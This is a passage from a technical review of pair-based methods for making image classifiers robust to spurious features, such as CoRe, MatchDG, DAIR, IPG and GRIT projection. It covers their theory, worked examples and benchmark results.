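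They also state that if the environments differ only in the nuisance factor, raising λ brings the risks together and recovers the causal predictor in the limit. The risks do come together, but a classifier can have the same risk in both environments and still make different predictions in each. Suppose the same birds, half of them waterbirds, appear once on water and once on land. A classifier that detects only the background calls every bird a waterbird in the first environment and a landbird in the second. It is right half the time in both, so the penalty is zero even though its answer changes for every bird.

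The average loss would normally rule out such a poor classifier, but it can also favour the wrong rule. Keep s = 1 and change only how X₂ depends on Y:

- first environment: X₂ ← Y + noise
- second environment: X₂ ← 2Y + noise

The rule X₁/2 + X₂/2 has a risk of 0.5 in both environments. The causal rule, "predict X₁", has a risk of 1 in both, so the objective is lower for the wrong rule at every λ. In a new environment with X₂ ← −Y + noise, the wrong rule's risk is 3.5, while the causal rule's is still 1. Requiring that environments differ only in the nuisance factor is therefore not enough for the limit claim to hold.

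Comparing predictions within pairs would expose the wrong rule. If the two images in a pair share X₁, Y and all the noise, the rule's predictions for them differ by Y/2. Richter and colleagues describe their penalty as acting on changes in predictions, but a risk gap is a weaker measure, and computing it doesn't require knowing which images are paired.

The method extends a linear one that Kania and Wit introduced in *Causal Regularization* (2022), which trades accuracy on the training data against guarantees for new data. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, work out what a linear predictor of this type guarantees when one assumes nothing about causes. They need two environments in which the variables have finite variance, and minimise

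(R₁ + R₂)/2 + (γ/2) · D.

Here D is a squared distance between the chosen coefficients and those at which the difference between the two risks has zero gradient, and γ sets the weight of D. They prove that this sum equals the worst risk over new environments that depart from the training average in the directions in which the two training environments differ, by an amount limited by γ.

A large γ therefore protects against larger changes of a kind already present in the data, but it need not lead to the causal rule. With training environments at s = 1 and s = 4, the fitted rule approaches "predict X₂" as γ grows, and risk extrapolation selects the same rule. Berarducci and colleagues accordingly treat stable prediction and causality as separate goals. Their result for the causal coefficients needs further conditions, including that the average product of each input and the causal rule's error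 be the same in both environments. This condition fails in the example because the average for X₂ is s, which differs between the environments.

### Equal predictions for the same object

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compare predictions directly. Their method, CoRe (short for conditional variance regularisation), uses groups of images that share both a class and an identity. The objective is

average loss + λ · (1/m) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)²,

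where m is the number of groups, nⱼ is the number of images in group j, and μⱼ is their mean output. The inner sum runs over the images in the group. For a pair, it amounts to a quarter of the squared difference between the two outputs. An image without a partner forms a group of its own and adds nothing, so a small share of grouped images is enough to run the method. In classification, f is the score before the network converts it into a probability.

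Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove two theorems about robustness. The first concerns arbitrarily large changes in the nuisance features. It assumes a logistic regression classifier, q-dimensional nuisance features that affect the pixels linearly, and at least q grouped examples in which those features vary in every direction. Under these assumptions, ERM has an infinite worst-case loss, while the worst-case loss of CoRe with an unlimited λ approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of data grows.

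With an unlimited penalty, each difference within a group forces the classifier to ignore one direction, so q independent differences make it ignore all the nuisance directions. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) almost certainly leaves some weight on one of them, and a large enough shift in that direction produces a confident wrong answer.

The second theorem covers small changes and allows other loss functions. It uses the standard deviation of the loss within each group instead of the variance of the prediction. Let C be the average of this standard deviation, and let ξ be the size of the change, as a squared distance relative to the natural variation within groups. The worst-case loss is then approximately

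training loss + √ξ · C.

So λ should be √ξ, which means doubling λ to protect against a change with four times the ξ. The approximation holds when the nuisance features vary little within groups and the future change is small, and it ignores sampling error. A developer still has to decide how large a change to expect. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest λ that does not raise the validation loss much.

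They trained small convolutional networks with and without the penalty on several tasks, and tested them both on data like the training data and on data in which the association had changed:

| Task | Nuisance feature | Grouped examples | Error on data like the training data, ERM and CoRe | Error after the change, ERM and CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or no glasses | JPEG quality | 5,000 of 20,000 | 2% and 13% | 65% and 28% |
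| Man or woman | Glasses | 500 of 16,982 | 2% and 6% | 39% and 24% |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | Movement | 50 of 20,000 | 3% and 4% | 41% and 9% |
| Horse or elephant | Colour | 250 of 1,850 | 24% and 30% | 52% and 30% |

CoRe had a higher error than ERM on familiar data in every row, because it discards a feature that is informative there. The stick-figure results show that a few pairs can be enough when the pairs are clean and the nuisance feature is simple. In the elephant task, each group contained only an elephant photograph and its greyscale copy, which differed little because elephants are already nearly grey. The network still became insensitive to much stronger colour changes, but its error was high, at 30%.

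For the JPEG task, the figures in the table come from pairing different photographs of the same person, which vary in pose, light and background as well as quality. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen instead paired each photograph with a recompressed copy of itself, the error after the change fell from 28% to 13%. Adding the same copies to the training set without the penalty hardly changed ERM's result, because low quality was still correlated with glasses in the enlarged set.

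Two checks on the task of telling men from women support the choice of groups. Penalising the variance among all images of the same class, regardless of identity, did not improve on ERM after the change. The error was 24% when the grouped examples had equal numbers of men and women, and 36% when they had only men.

The penalty can help even without a deliberate change in the data. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained glasses detectors on five sets, each with just under 300 photographs of ten people, and tested them on other people. Error rates ranged from 18.1% to 26.0% with ERM and from 14.8% to 21.5% with CoRe. In such a small set, some backgrounds or hairstyles correlate with glasses by chance.

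A further test used rotated handwritten digits to see whether the penalty needs fewer augmented images than pooling does. With a few rotated copies in the training set, the CoRe network had a 10% error rate on rotated test digits. The paper reports 22% accuracy for the standard network, but this is probably an error rate, since that network also trained on rotated copies. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen conclude that CoRe matches ordinary augmentation with substantially fewer augmented samples, which agrees with the later theorem of Yang and colleagues.

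### Equal representations, with or without known pairs

A penalty can also act on the representation Φ, the features that the network computes before its final layers. This is stricter than comparing predictions, because two images with the same features must get the same prediction, but a classifier can ignore a difference in features and still give both images the same prediction.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* uses such a penalty for images of the same object in different environments:

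Σ loss + λ · Σ dist(Φ(x), Φ(x′)),

where the second sum runs over the matched images x and x′. A small counterexample in the paper shows how the common requirement that needs no pairs, the same distribution of Φ in every environment within each class, can fail. Let c be the causal feature, with label 1 if c is at least 0 and label 0 otherwise. The classifier receives x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α, where α is 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 0 in the test environment.

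| Environment | α | Range of c, label 1 | Range of c, label 0 | Range of x₁, label 1 | Range of x₁, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All the distributions are uniform. Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training environments, so it meets the requirement, and the rule "label 1 if x₁ is at least 1.5" is always right in training. In the test environment, it correctly labels only a quarter of the examples with label 1, and its overall accuracy is 62.5%. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c and predicts the label correctly in every environment, but it fails the requirement because the distribution of c changes within each class. Pairs point to x₁ − x₂, the right answer, because when an object with a given c appears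 in both training environments, x₁ differs by 1 between them and x₁ − x₂ stays the same.

Where the true pairs are unknown, the paper's algorithm, MatchDG, estimates them:

1. Match each image with a random image of the same class from another environment.
2. Train a network to bring the features of matched images together and push those of different classes apart.
3. Every few passes through the data, replace each match with the image of the same class whose features are now nearest. Repeat until the features settle.
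4. Match the images one last time, and train a classifier with the penalty on these matches.

The algorithm assumes that images of the same class have more similar causal features than images of different classes. This assumption gives little basis for choosing which of two waterbirds better matches a third, so the quality of the matches has to be tested empirically.

Rotated digits allow a check, because each digit appears at every angle and the true pairs are therefore known. Among the matches that MatchDG found, 29% were true pairs, against 16% for matches based on the features of an ERM network. On a harder collection of clothing images the figures were 18% and 2%. Imperfect matches still improved the classifier. These are the accuracies on digits at 0° and 90°, after training at angles in between:

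| Training angles | ERM | Random matches within a class | MatchDG | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| 30°, 45° | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |

True pairs help most when the test data are far from the training data. With two training angles, they raise ERM's accuracy by almost 21 points, and MatchDG achieves about half of that gain.

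The gains were smaller on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With an 18-layer network, ERM averaged 81.7% and MatchDG 83.2%. A hybrid that added real pairs from ordinary augmentation averaged 84.4%, below the best competing method's 85.2%. On chest X-rays from three sources, the training images without pneumonia were all shifted downwards to create a spurious correlation. The hybrid raised accuracy from 55.1% to 64.3% when one source was used for testing, but on another it scored 60.6%, no better than ERM's 60.9% and below IRM's 63.3%.

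Unlike the IRMv1 penalty, a penalty on the distance between matched features does not vanish when the network memorises its training images. In the rotation experiments, this distance stayed large under ERM even after the training error had reached zero.

### Equal losses

All the penalties on predictions or features are designed for pairs whose two images should get the same answer, so they are unsuitable for edits that change the label. If someone removes one of two zebras from a picture, the answer to "How many zebras are there?" changes from two to one, and a network with identical features for both pictures cannot answer correctly for both.

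Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, therefore compare how well the network does on each member. Their method, DAIR, takes the loss ℓ on the original with its own label and the loss ℓ′ on the altered version with its own label, and minimises

ℓ/2 + ℓ′/2 + λ · (√ℓ − √ℓ′)².

The network has to give the correct answer about the same probability for both pictures in a pair. This is weaker than requiring equal predictions, even when the label stays the same. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cow probabilities of 70% for cow, 20% for camel and 10% for horse, and gives the paired picture 70%, 10% and 20%. The cross-entropy losses are equal because cow gets 70% both times. With only two classes and an unchanged label, equal cross-entropy losses imply equal probabilities.

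The square roots keep DAIR's penalty mild at the start of training, when the losses are large, so the network can learn the task first. For losses of 9 and 4, the absolute difference is 5 but the DAIR penalty is only 1. For losses of 1 and 0, the difference and the penalty are both 1. Huang and colleagues found that with the absolute difference as the penalty and a large λ, the network deteriorated into random guessing.

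A task with the digits 6 and 9 shows the advantage of comparing losses rather than outputs. Each training image had a copy turned upside down, with the label switched from 6 to 9 or from 9 to 6, and the test images were rotated by 45°. Pooling the copies with the originals made the network worse than ERM without copies. A penalty on the outputs did not beat ERM either, and its accuracy fell as λ rose, as one would expect from forcing a 6 and a 9 to get the same answer. Only DAIR with square roots beat ERM. The best λ varied between 0.2 and 100 across the paper's main tasks, so the method still needs tuning.

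### Equal average contributions

Invariance Pair-Guided learning (IPG), the method of Surner and colleagues, compares averages over many pairs and has no fixed λ. It needs ordered pairs, for example with a red digit always first and the same digit in green always second. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pairs and, for each image, calculate how much every feature contributes to every class. The contribution of feature i to class k is zᵢ · Wᵢₖ, where zᵢ is the feature's value in the last hidden layer and Wᵢₖ is its weight for that class.
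2. Average these contributions over the red images and over the green images, which gives two matrices, R̄₁ and R̄₂.
3. Calculate d = ‖R̄₁ − R̄₂‖, the size of the strongest pattern in the difference between them, and adjust the network's weights to reduce d. Surner and colleagues call the gradient for this adjustment the corrective gradient.
4. Adjust the weights again to reduce the ordinary loss on a batch of training images.

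A threshold controls the balance between the ordinary gradient and the corrective gradient. The program uses a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities differ between the first and second members of the pairs. If the result exceeds the threshold, the program rescales the ordinary gradient to a set fraction of the corrective gradient's length. That fraction was 0.1 on Coloured MNIST and 0.5 on Waterbird-100, so the correction dominates while the network depends noticeably on the nuisance feature. Below the threshold, the ordinary gradient may be up to twice as long as the corrective one.

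Averaging removes what is peculiar to individual digits and leaves what the red images have in common, but it can also hide a dependence on colour. If changing red to green raises a feature's contribution by 1 for half the digits and lowers it by 1 for the other half, the averages are equal and the corrective gradient has no difference to reduce. The threshold may still respond to the changes within pairs, but it only limits the ordinary gradient and does not correct the dependence.

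With 300 pairs, IPG reached 72.7% on the reversed test environment of Coloured MNIST, close to the 73.1% of a network trained on grey images and above the 66.9% of IRM. Surner and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with IRM is not entirely fair, because the pairs show directly that colour should not matter, while IRM has to infer this from two environments. DAIR, which got the same kind of information from recoloured copies, scored 72.6% or 73.1% depending on how the copies were chosen. A version of IPG that made new pairs for every batch scored 73.3%. Differences this small are weak evidence of which penalty is better. A method with clean pairs that isolate colour can do about as well as one that never receives colour.

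Waterbird-100 is a harder test because its training set has no exceptions to the link between bird and background. Surner and colleagues made 300 pairs by placing the same bird on the other type of background. IPG reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%, with a spread of 3.4 points, against 37.2% for ERM. The best earlier method in their comparison, the language-guided training of Petryk and colleagues, reached 56.7%. When the task was to classify the background and the pairs differed in the bird instead, IPG raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 84.5%.

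Surner and colleagues used outside information beyond the 300 pairs. They selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and measuring this normally requires labelled examples of the combinations missing from the training set. The method did less well on CelebA, where clean pairs were harder to make.

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, pair two visual explanations of a single image. They train one classifier to predict the class and another to predict the nuisance feature. For each classifier, they make a heat map of the image regions that contributed to its prediction, and the penalty grows as the two maps become more similar. If the second classifier relies on the lake, the penalty discourages the first from relying on it too. The method needs a nuisance label for every training image, but no second image.

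On the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures with misleading backgrounds, eX2L reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.3%, against 55.4% for the best alternative tested. On Waterbirds its lead was 1.5 points. Medina and colleagues used results on Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST to shortlist their similarity measures, so the small leads on those two datasets may be partly due to selection. Heat maps are in principle a poor fit for Coloured MNIST, since a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

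### Why a constant answer satisfies every penalty

A network that gives every image the same answer has no differences within pairs to penalise, so only its errors on the labels count against it. Its predictions have zero variance, and if its features are constant too, the distance between matched images and the difference between IPG's averages are both zero. Its losses on two images with the same label are equal, and so are its average risks in two environments with the same mix of labels. eX2L penalises similarity instead, but a classifier that ignores the image has a blank heat map, so there is no overlap to penalise.

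In the three-variable model, the labels are enough to rule out the constant answer. "Predict 0" and "predict X₁" both have a penalty of zero, but their errors are 2 and 1, so predicting X₁ gives a lower objective however large λ becomes. As with IRMv1, a neural network may still end up near the constant answer if the penalty is strong too early in training. The collapse with the absolute difference in losses is an example.

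If pairs differ in the causal feature, a strong penalty pushes even a perfectly optimised network towards a constant answer. Suppose that X₁ varies within pairs as much as X₂ does, and independently of it. The penalty becomes k·(a² + b²), and at k = 8 the best weights are 0.09 on X₁ and 0.17 on X₂, instead of 0.9 and 0.1 when only X₂ varies. With both features varying, the rule relies more on the nuisance feature than on the cause, and both weights approach zero as k grows.

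## Removing the feature directions in which pairs differ

A consistency penalty of finite strength leaves some weight on the nuisance feature. A developer can avoid this by first deleting the feature directions in which pair members differ and then training the classifier. Bai and colleagues developed this approach in a 2025 paper as Noisy Counterfactual Matching (NCM), and renamed it Geometric Robustness Invariant Training (GRIT) in an October 2026 revision. The algorithm is essentially the same, but the revision has a more general theory and new experiments.

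Bai and colleagues cite two earlier methods based on a similar idea. A 2005 method for recognising speakers removes directions related to the recording channel. A 2016 method for word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) estimates a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removes it. Bai and colleagues add an analysis of what happens when the pairs are few and noisy.

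### The algorithm

The method needs a pretrained network φ, whose weights stay fixed, and k invariant pairs. In the main experiments φ is the image encoder of CLIP, which turns a picture into 512 numbers. The steps are:

1. Compute the features of both images in each pair and subtract: δⱼ = φ(xⱼ) − φ(xⱼ′).
2. Put the differences side by side in a matrix and apply a singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in order of how much of the differences' total squared length lies along each.
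3. Take the first r directions as an estimate of the *unstable subspace*, the part of the feature space that represents nuisance features.
4. Project these directions out of every feature vector z, replacing it with z − (u₁·z)u₁ − … − (uᵣ·z)uᵣ.
5. Train a classifier on the projected features, and apply the same projection to new images.

The classifier's output then cannot change when an image's features move along a removed direction. This holds for both linear classifiers and neural networks, whatever the training objective. For a linear classifier, the projection amounts to requiring its coefficients to be perpendicular to u₁, …, uᵣ.

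Standard principal component analysis would subtract the average difference before step 2, but GRIT does not. If every difference is "red minus green", the average difference is the colour direction itself, and subtracting it would erase the signal.

### What pair noise does to an exact constraint

In the three-variable model, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. At s = 1, the rule aX₁ + bX₂ has a training error of (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + b². Suppose a clean pair differs by 0 in X₁ and by 1 in X₂. Projecting out the direction of this difference forces b to zero, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then sets a to 1, which is the causal rule. A difference of 0.1 in X₂ would have the same effect, because projection depends only on the direction of the difference, whereas a penalty also depends on its size.

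If the pair also differs by 0.2 in X₁, the difference is (0.2, 1) and the constraint becomes 0.2a + b = 0. Substituting b = −0.2a gives a training error of 2 − 1.2a + 0.72a², which is lowest at a = 0.83 and b = −0.17. The rule still depends on X₂, but with the opposite sign to the ERM rule.

A second noisy pair makes matters worse if the developer removes every direction in which the pairs differ. For example, the differences (0.2, 1) and (−0.1, 1) point in different directions, so they span both dimensions, and the only rule perpendicular to both is a = b = 0. Removing only the main direction avoids this. That direction is roughly (0.05, 1), because the errors in X₁ partly cancel, and removing it gives coefficients of 0.99 and −0.05.

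| Method | a | b | Training error | Change in prediction if X₂ rises by one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500,000 |
| Projection, one clean pair | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Projection, one noisy pair | 0.83 | −0.17 | 1.50 | −167,000 |
| Projection, two noisy pairs, both directions | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Projection, two noisy pairs, main direction | 0.99 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −51,000 |
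| Penalty on the two noisy pairs, λ = 8 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 89,000 |
| Penalty on the two noisy pairs, λ = 98 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 1.50 | 3,200 |

Noise affects a penalty differently, as the last two rows show. The penalty acts on every direction in which the pairs differ, in proportion to the squared size of the differences. A small λ leaves much of the weight on X₂ in place, while a large λ removes it but also shrinks the weight on the cause, X₁, because the pairs differ slightly in X₁ too.

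More pairs do not solve this problem for the penalty. If the noise is independent between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both variables, then the main direction with unlimited pairs is exactly X₂. Projection therefore recovers the causal rule, but the penalty with λ = 98 gives coefficients of 0.20 and 0.02.

The projection also fails under some kinds of noise. If every pair differs by (0.2, 1), perhaps because the editing program always makes the same mistake, the estimate remains wrong however many pairs there are. The result is worse if the pairs differ more in the cause than in the nuisance feature. With differences of (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.1), the main direction is X₁, the cause. The method then deletes X₁ and predicts Y from X₂ alone, with a coefficient of 2/3.

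Bai and colleagues prove that the leading directions are exactly the nuisance directions under two conditions, both necessary. First, across the pairs, differences in nuisance directions must be uncorrelated with differences in stable directions, which rules out the constant editing mistake. Second, the pairs must differ more in the weakest nuisance direction than in any stable direction. Individual pairs can therefore be noisy as long as the whole collection meets these conditions.

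### How many clean pairs are enough

With clean pairs, this method needs the same number of pairs as an unlimited consistency penalty. If nuisance features occupy q dimensions, q pairs are enough, provided that no pair's difference is a linear combination of the others. In the 2025 version, Bai and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained after this projection has the same average loss in a new environment as in training, as long as environments differ only in the nuisance features.

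They checked this on synthetic data with 20 nuisance dimensions. Twenty clean pairs were enough for the best attainable performance, and performance declined as they added noise to the pairs. In the linear analysis of Rosenfeld and colleagues, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) similarly needs more environments than nuisance features. Twenty more edited pictures are usually much easier to obtain than 20 more environments.

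The count does not establish how large q is for photographs. The 2025 version cites the "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis, which holds that only a few of the processes behind the data change between environments. If that is right, q could be small even when a picture has thousands of pixels, though a few changes in the world could still alter a network's features in many directions.

### Bounding the loss in a new environment

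The 2025 bound for noisy pairs starts from an imagined partner for each test image, showing how the same object would have looked in a training environment. A linear classifier with coefficients θ gives the two images scores that differ by θ·(difference in features). The logistic loss never changes by more than the score does. The test risk is therefore at most the training risk plus the average size of this change in score, and the projection removes part of the change. For logistic regression the result is

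test risk ≤ training risk + ‖θ‖ · √(λ₁·D² + λₛ₊₁).

The square root measures misalignment between the directions removed and the directions in which test images differ from their partners. Here λ₁, λ₂, … are the mean squared differences along those directions, from largest to smallest, and s is the smaller of r and q. D is the distance between the estimated subspace and the true one, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The term λₛ₊₁ is the largest variation that the projection leaves in place, and it is zero if r is at least q. (For squared error, a similar bound has a factor of 2 in front of both the training risk and the misalignment.)

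Pair noise enters through D. Let σ₁, σ₂, … be the singular values of the matrix of clean differences, and ε the matrix of noise added to it. If the noise is small enough, a standard theorem from matrix perturbation theory gives

D ≤ 2‖ε‖ / (σₛ − σₛ₊₁).

The estimate is therefore good when the pairs vary strongly in every nuisance direction and the noise is weak by comparison.

The 2026 version, which lets the mix of stable features change between environments, takes these features to be a projection onto some *stable* subspace. For logistic loss, the test risk is then at most

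training risk + C + ρ · (weight left on the nuisance directions),

where C is the effect of a change in how common the stable features are, and ρ limits the size of the nuisance shift. Pairs can reduce the last term but not C. If a new hospital has older patients, for example, a perfectly invariant classifier may still have a higher loss there.

A further theorem estimates the effect of noisy pairs. It assumes that the noise is independent between pairs, averages zero and has the same variance σ² in every direction. Let g be the mean squared clean difference in the weakest nuisance direction and d the number of features. If the developer removes at least q directions and has somewhat more than d pairs, the excess risk from misestimating the subspace is at most proportional to

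(√(σ²/g) + σ²/g) · √((d + log(1/η))/k),

with probability at least 1 − η. Four times as many pairs halve this term. If the noise's standard deviation doubles from 10% to 20% of the weakest signal, keeping the term constant takes about 4.8 times as many pairs.

Bai and colleagues construct cases in which the excess risk is of this order, so no better analysis could remove the dependence on noise and pair count in general. Their bound for the consistency penalty contains the term λσ²‖w\*‖²/2, where w\* is the best stable classifier, and another term that shrinks as λ grows. Even at the best λ, the sum of these two terms does not fall as pairs are added. This is only an upper bound, so the penalty could perform better, but the three-variable example shows the same effect.

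A developer cannot use any of these formulas to certify a particular classifier, because the constants are unknown and measuring g or σ² requires knowing which part of each difference is noise.

### Choosing how many directions to remove

The three-variable model is a simple example of the trade-off. With the two noisy pairs, setting r = 0 gives the ERM rule, r = 1 gives nearly the causal rule, and r = 2 gives a constant prediction.

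If r is below q, at least q − r nuisance dimensions survive the projection, and a classifier can still use them. Bai and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier puts any weight on the nuisance directions, some sequence of environments makes its error rate approach 100%. These environments involve ever larger shifts, so the result describes a worst case that real backgrounds may never reach.

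Removing too many directions does more limited harm. If the unstable subspace is known exactly, removing extra directions raises the training risk of logistic regression by at most L²δ²/8, where δ is the weight that the best stable classifier puts on the extra directions and L measures the size of the features. Removing a direction that this classifier does not use leaves the risk unchanged, and halving the weight on a direction quarters the bound.

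GRIT chooses r by validation. As with λ in IRM, in-domain validation on Coloured MNIST would favour a setting that leaves colour in, so the 2026 experiments included a third validation environment, where colour disagrees with the label 30% of the time. The program chose the settings with the highest minimum accuracy over the three environments. A rule that uses only colour has a minimum of 70%, compared with 75% for the digit rule, so this procedure can select a classifier that ignores colour. With only the first two environments, the minimum for colour would be 80%.

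The procedure needs labelled examples in which the spurious correlation is weaker than in training, although it does not use the reversed test environment. Having pairs does not remove the need for these examples when r is unknown.

### A test with known nuisance directions

Nobody knows the true unstable subspace in photographs, so Bai and colleagues built CueMNIST, in which each digit appears with two colour cues, a frame and a header. Each cue agrees with the label 95% of the time in training, and both are reversed in the test. Every image has 96 features, and exactly two known directions carry the cues. The two images in each pair differ in one cue, and the researchers add random noise to every feature difference.

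Two clean pairs would be enough here, but noisy pairs are much less informative. At the standard noise level, the noise had an average squared length of 0.96 per difference, compared with 2 for the clean signal. These were the accuracies with both cues reversed:

| Pairs | Noise (standard deviation per feature) | Projection | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1 | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 0.1 | 75.9% | 71.6% |
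| 4,096 | 0.1 | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| 256 | 0.3 | 35.9% | 39.1% |

A classifier trained after removing the two true directions scored 80.3%, so estimating the directions from 4,096 noisy pairs worked almost as well as knowing them exactly. The error in the estimated subspace fell in proportion to 1/√k for large k, as the theory predicts.

The penalty worked better than projection when there were few pairs or the noise was strong. The estimated directions are then inaccurate, and deleting them can leave the classifier more dependent on the cues than shrinking many directions slightly. With 64 pairs, the cues accounted for 9.1% of the length of the projected classifier's coefficient vector, compared with 5.6% for the penalised classifier.

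With many pairs, projection was clearly better than the penalty. However, at 4,096 pairs, the program selected the largest available penalty weight in nine of ten repetitions, so the penalty might have done better with an even larger weight.

The strength of the weaker cue mattered more than the number of pairs. With 256 pairs at the standard noise level, Bai and colleagues reduced the mean squared difference in one cue from 1 to 1/64 and left the other unchanged. Accuracy after projection fell from 75.9% to 3.4%. The pairs still differed in both cues, but the difference in the weaker one was close to the noise, and the classifier continued to use that cue.

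### Results on image benchmarks

The 2025 version compared NCM with ERM and other methods on three image collections, using linear classifiers on CLIP features:

| Test | ERM | NCM |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, reversed colours | 9.3% | 69.3% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 78.1% | 81.2% |
| PACS | 93.7% | 95.3% |

The gain on Coloured MNIST is large because colour is a single, simple nuisance feature and the pairs isolate it. ERM scores close to the 10% that a classifier using only colour would get, while NCM comes within six points of the 75% ceiling set by the label noise. On PACS the gain is only 1.6 points, but this is about a quarter of the remaining errors.

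NCM tied for the best result on Coloured MNIST with LISA, which trains on mixtures of two examples, and on PACS with MatchDG, which learns its own matches between images. These ties weaken the case for making pairs by hand when a method that doesn't need them is available.

On Waterbirds, the method's success depended on the source of the pairs. It failed when Bai and colleagues paired existing images at random or matched each image with its nearest neighbour. This is the expected effect of pair noise, because the main directions in which two different birds differ may include features that identify the class.

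The 2026 experiments tested whether the projection also helps other training objectives. Coloured MNIST came with 256 pairs, each showing one digit in both colours, and Waterbirds with 240 pairs, each showing one bird on land and on water. For each objective, Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP features in three ways: without pairs, with a consistency penalty on the classifier's outputs, and after projection. In addition to ERM, IRMv1, V-REx and LISA, they used:

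- Spectral Decoupling, which penalises large outputs
- Risk Distribution Matching, which brings the distribution of losses in the worst environment closer to the overall distribution
- Fishr, which equalises the variance of the gradients across environments
- GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss

The first three columns of results are accuracies on Coloured MNIST with reversed colours, and the last three are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. All are averages over ten runs.

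| Objective | MNIST, no pairs | MNIST, penalty | MNIST, GRIT | Birds, no pairs | Birds, penalty | Birds, GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Spectral Decoupling | 17.0% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 52.1% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Risk Distribution Matching | 40.0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 52.8% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 47.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
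| V-REx | 54.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% | 48.3% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Fishr | 65.3% | 65.3% | 68.9% | 47.2% | 76.7% | 80.8% |
| GroupDRO | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| LISA | 36.7% | 61.6% | 67.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

GRIT improved on training without pairs in all 16 settings, and on the consistency penalty in every setting except Risk Distribution Matching on Waterbirds. Some of these 15 improvements over the penalty are very small. With GroupDRO on Waterbirds, the difference was 0.25 points (95% interval −0.44 to 0.95).

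On Coloured MNIST, the choice of objective made little difference to scores after projection. Scores without pairs ranged from 17.0% to 65.3%, but with GRIT they were all between 67.6% and 70.3%. On Waterbirds the objective still mattered, perhaps because the projection does not correct the small number of training images in the rare groups. GroupDRO, which uses group labels, scored 79.8% without using the pairing, almost ten points more than ERM with GRIT.

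The Waterbirds comparison measures only the benefit of knowing which images are paired. Every method, including plain ERM, trained on both labelled images in each pair, so all of them saw the edited images. The pairs replaced 240 ordinary images, and each group kept the same number of training images as in the original dataset. Using the pairing raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 17.4 points.

The advantage over the penalty is less certain, because it depends on how thoroughly the experimenters tuned each method. They tried four penalty weights, from 0.01 to 10, and four values of r, from 2 to 24. Their penalty stands in for the type used by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen and does not reproduce any complete earlier method. The ten runs also shared one set of pairs, so their spread does not measure how much the results would change with new pairs.

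The two versions of the paper use different set-ups, so their scores are not directly comparable. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.1% in the 2025 version and 52.7% in the 2026 version. LISA tied with NCM on Coloured MNIST in the earlier experiments but scored only 36.7% without pairs in the later ones. Projection improves results in both versions, but the size of the improvement varies a great deal.

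### When nuisance features do not form a subspace

Everything so far assumes that a fixed set of directions separates nuisance features from stable ones, but this assumption can fail. Suppose a network describes each picture with two numbers, (v, vc), where v is the brightness and c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. If brightness rises from 1 to 2, the features of a waterbird change by (1, 1) and those of a landbird by (1, −1). With equal numbers of both, the differences within pairs have no main direction, and removing both directions leaves nothing, even though the sign of the second number identifies the bird at any brightness.

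In this example, the direction of the nuisance change depends on the class. Something similar could happen in CLIP if a forest background changes a duck's features differently from a sparrow's. Even a perfect pair of images would then produce a noisy pair of features, because the features mix information about the bird and its surroundings. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their image pairs preserve the object but do not guarantee that the features meet the theory's assumptions.

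Measurements on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of cars, suggest that the unstable subspace is not small in practice. It took 151 of CLIP's 512 feature directions to account for 90% of the squared length of the changes caused by background alone. GRIT removed at most 24 directions in the comparison of eight objectives, so it probably removed the strongest part of the background signal and left many weaker directions. That would be consistent with its large gains, which still fall short of full invariance.

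Removing more directions risks deleting information about the class. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) describes this risk for removing protected attributes, such as gender, from vision-language models. If the attribute and the task share directions, projection can also remove useful parts of the features. Its method adds back a neutral average along the removed directions, but this shifts all the features by the same amount, so it does not restore the differences between images.

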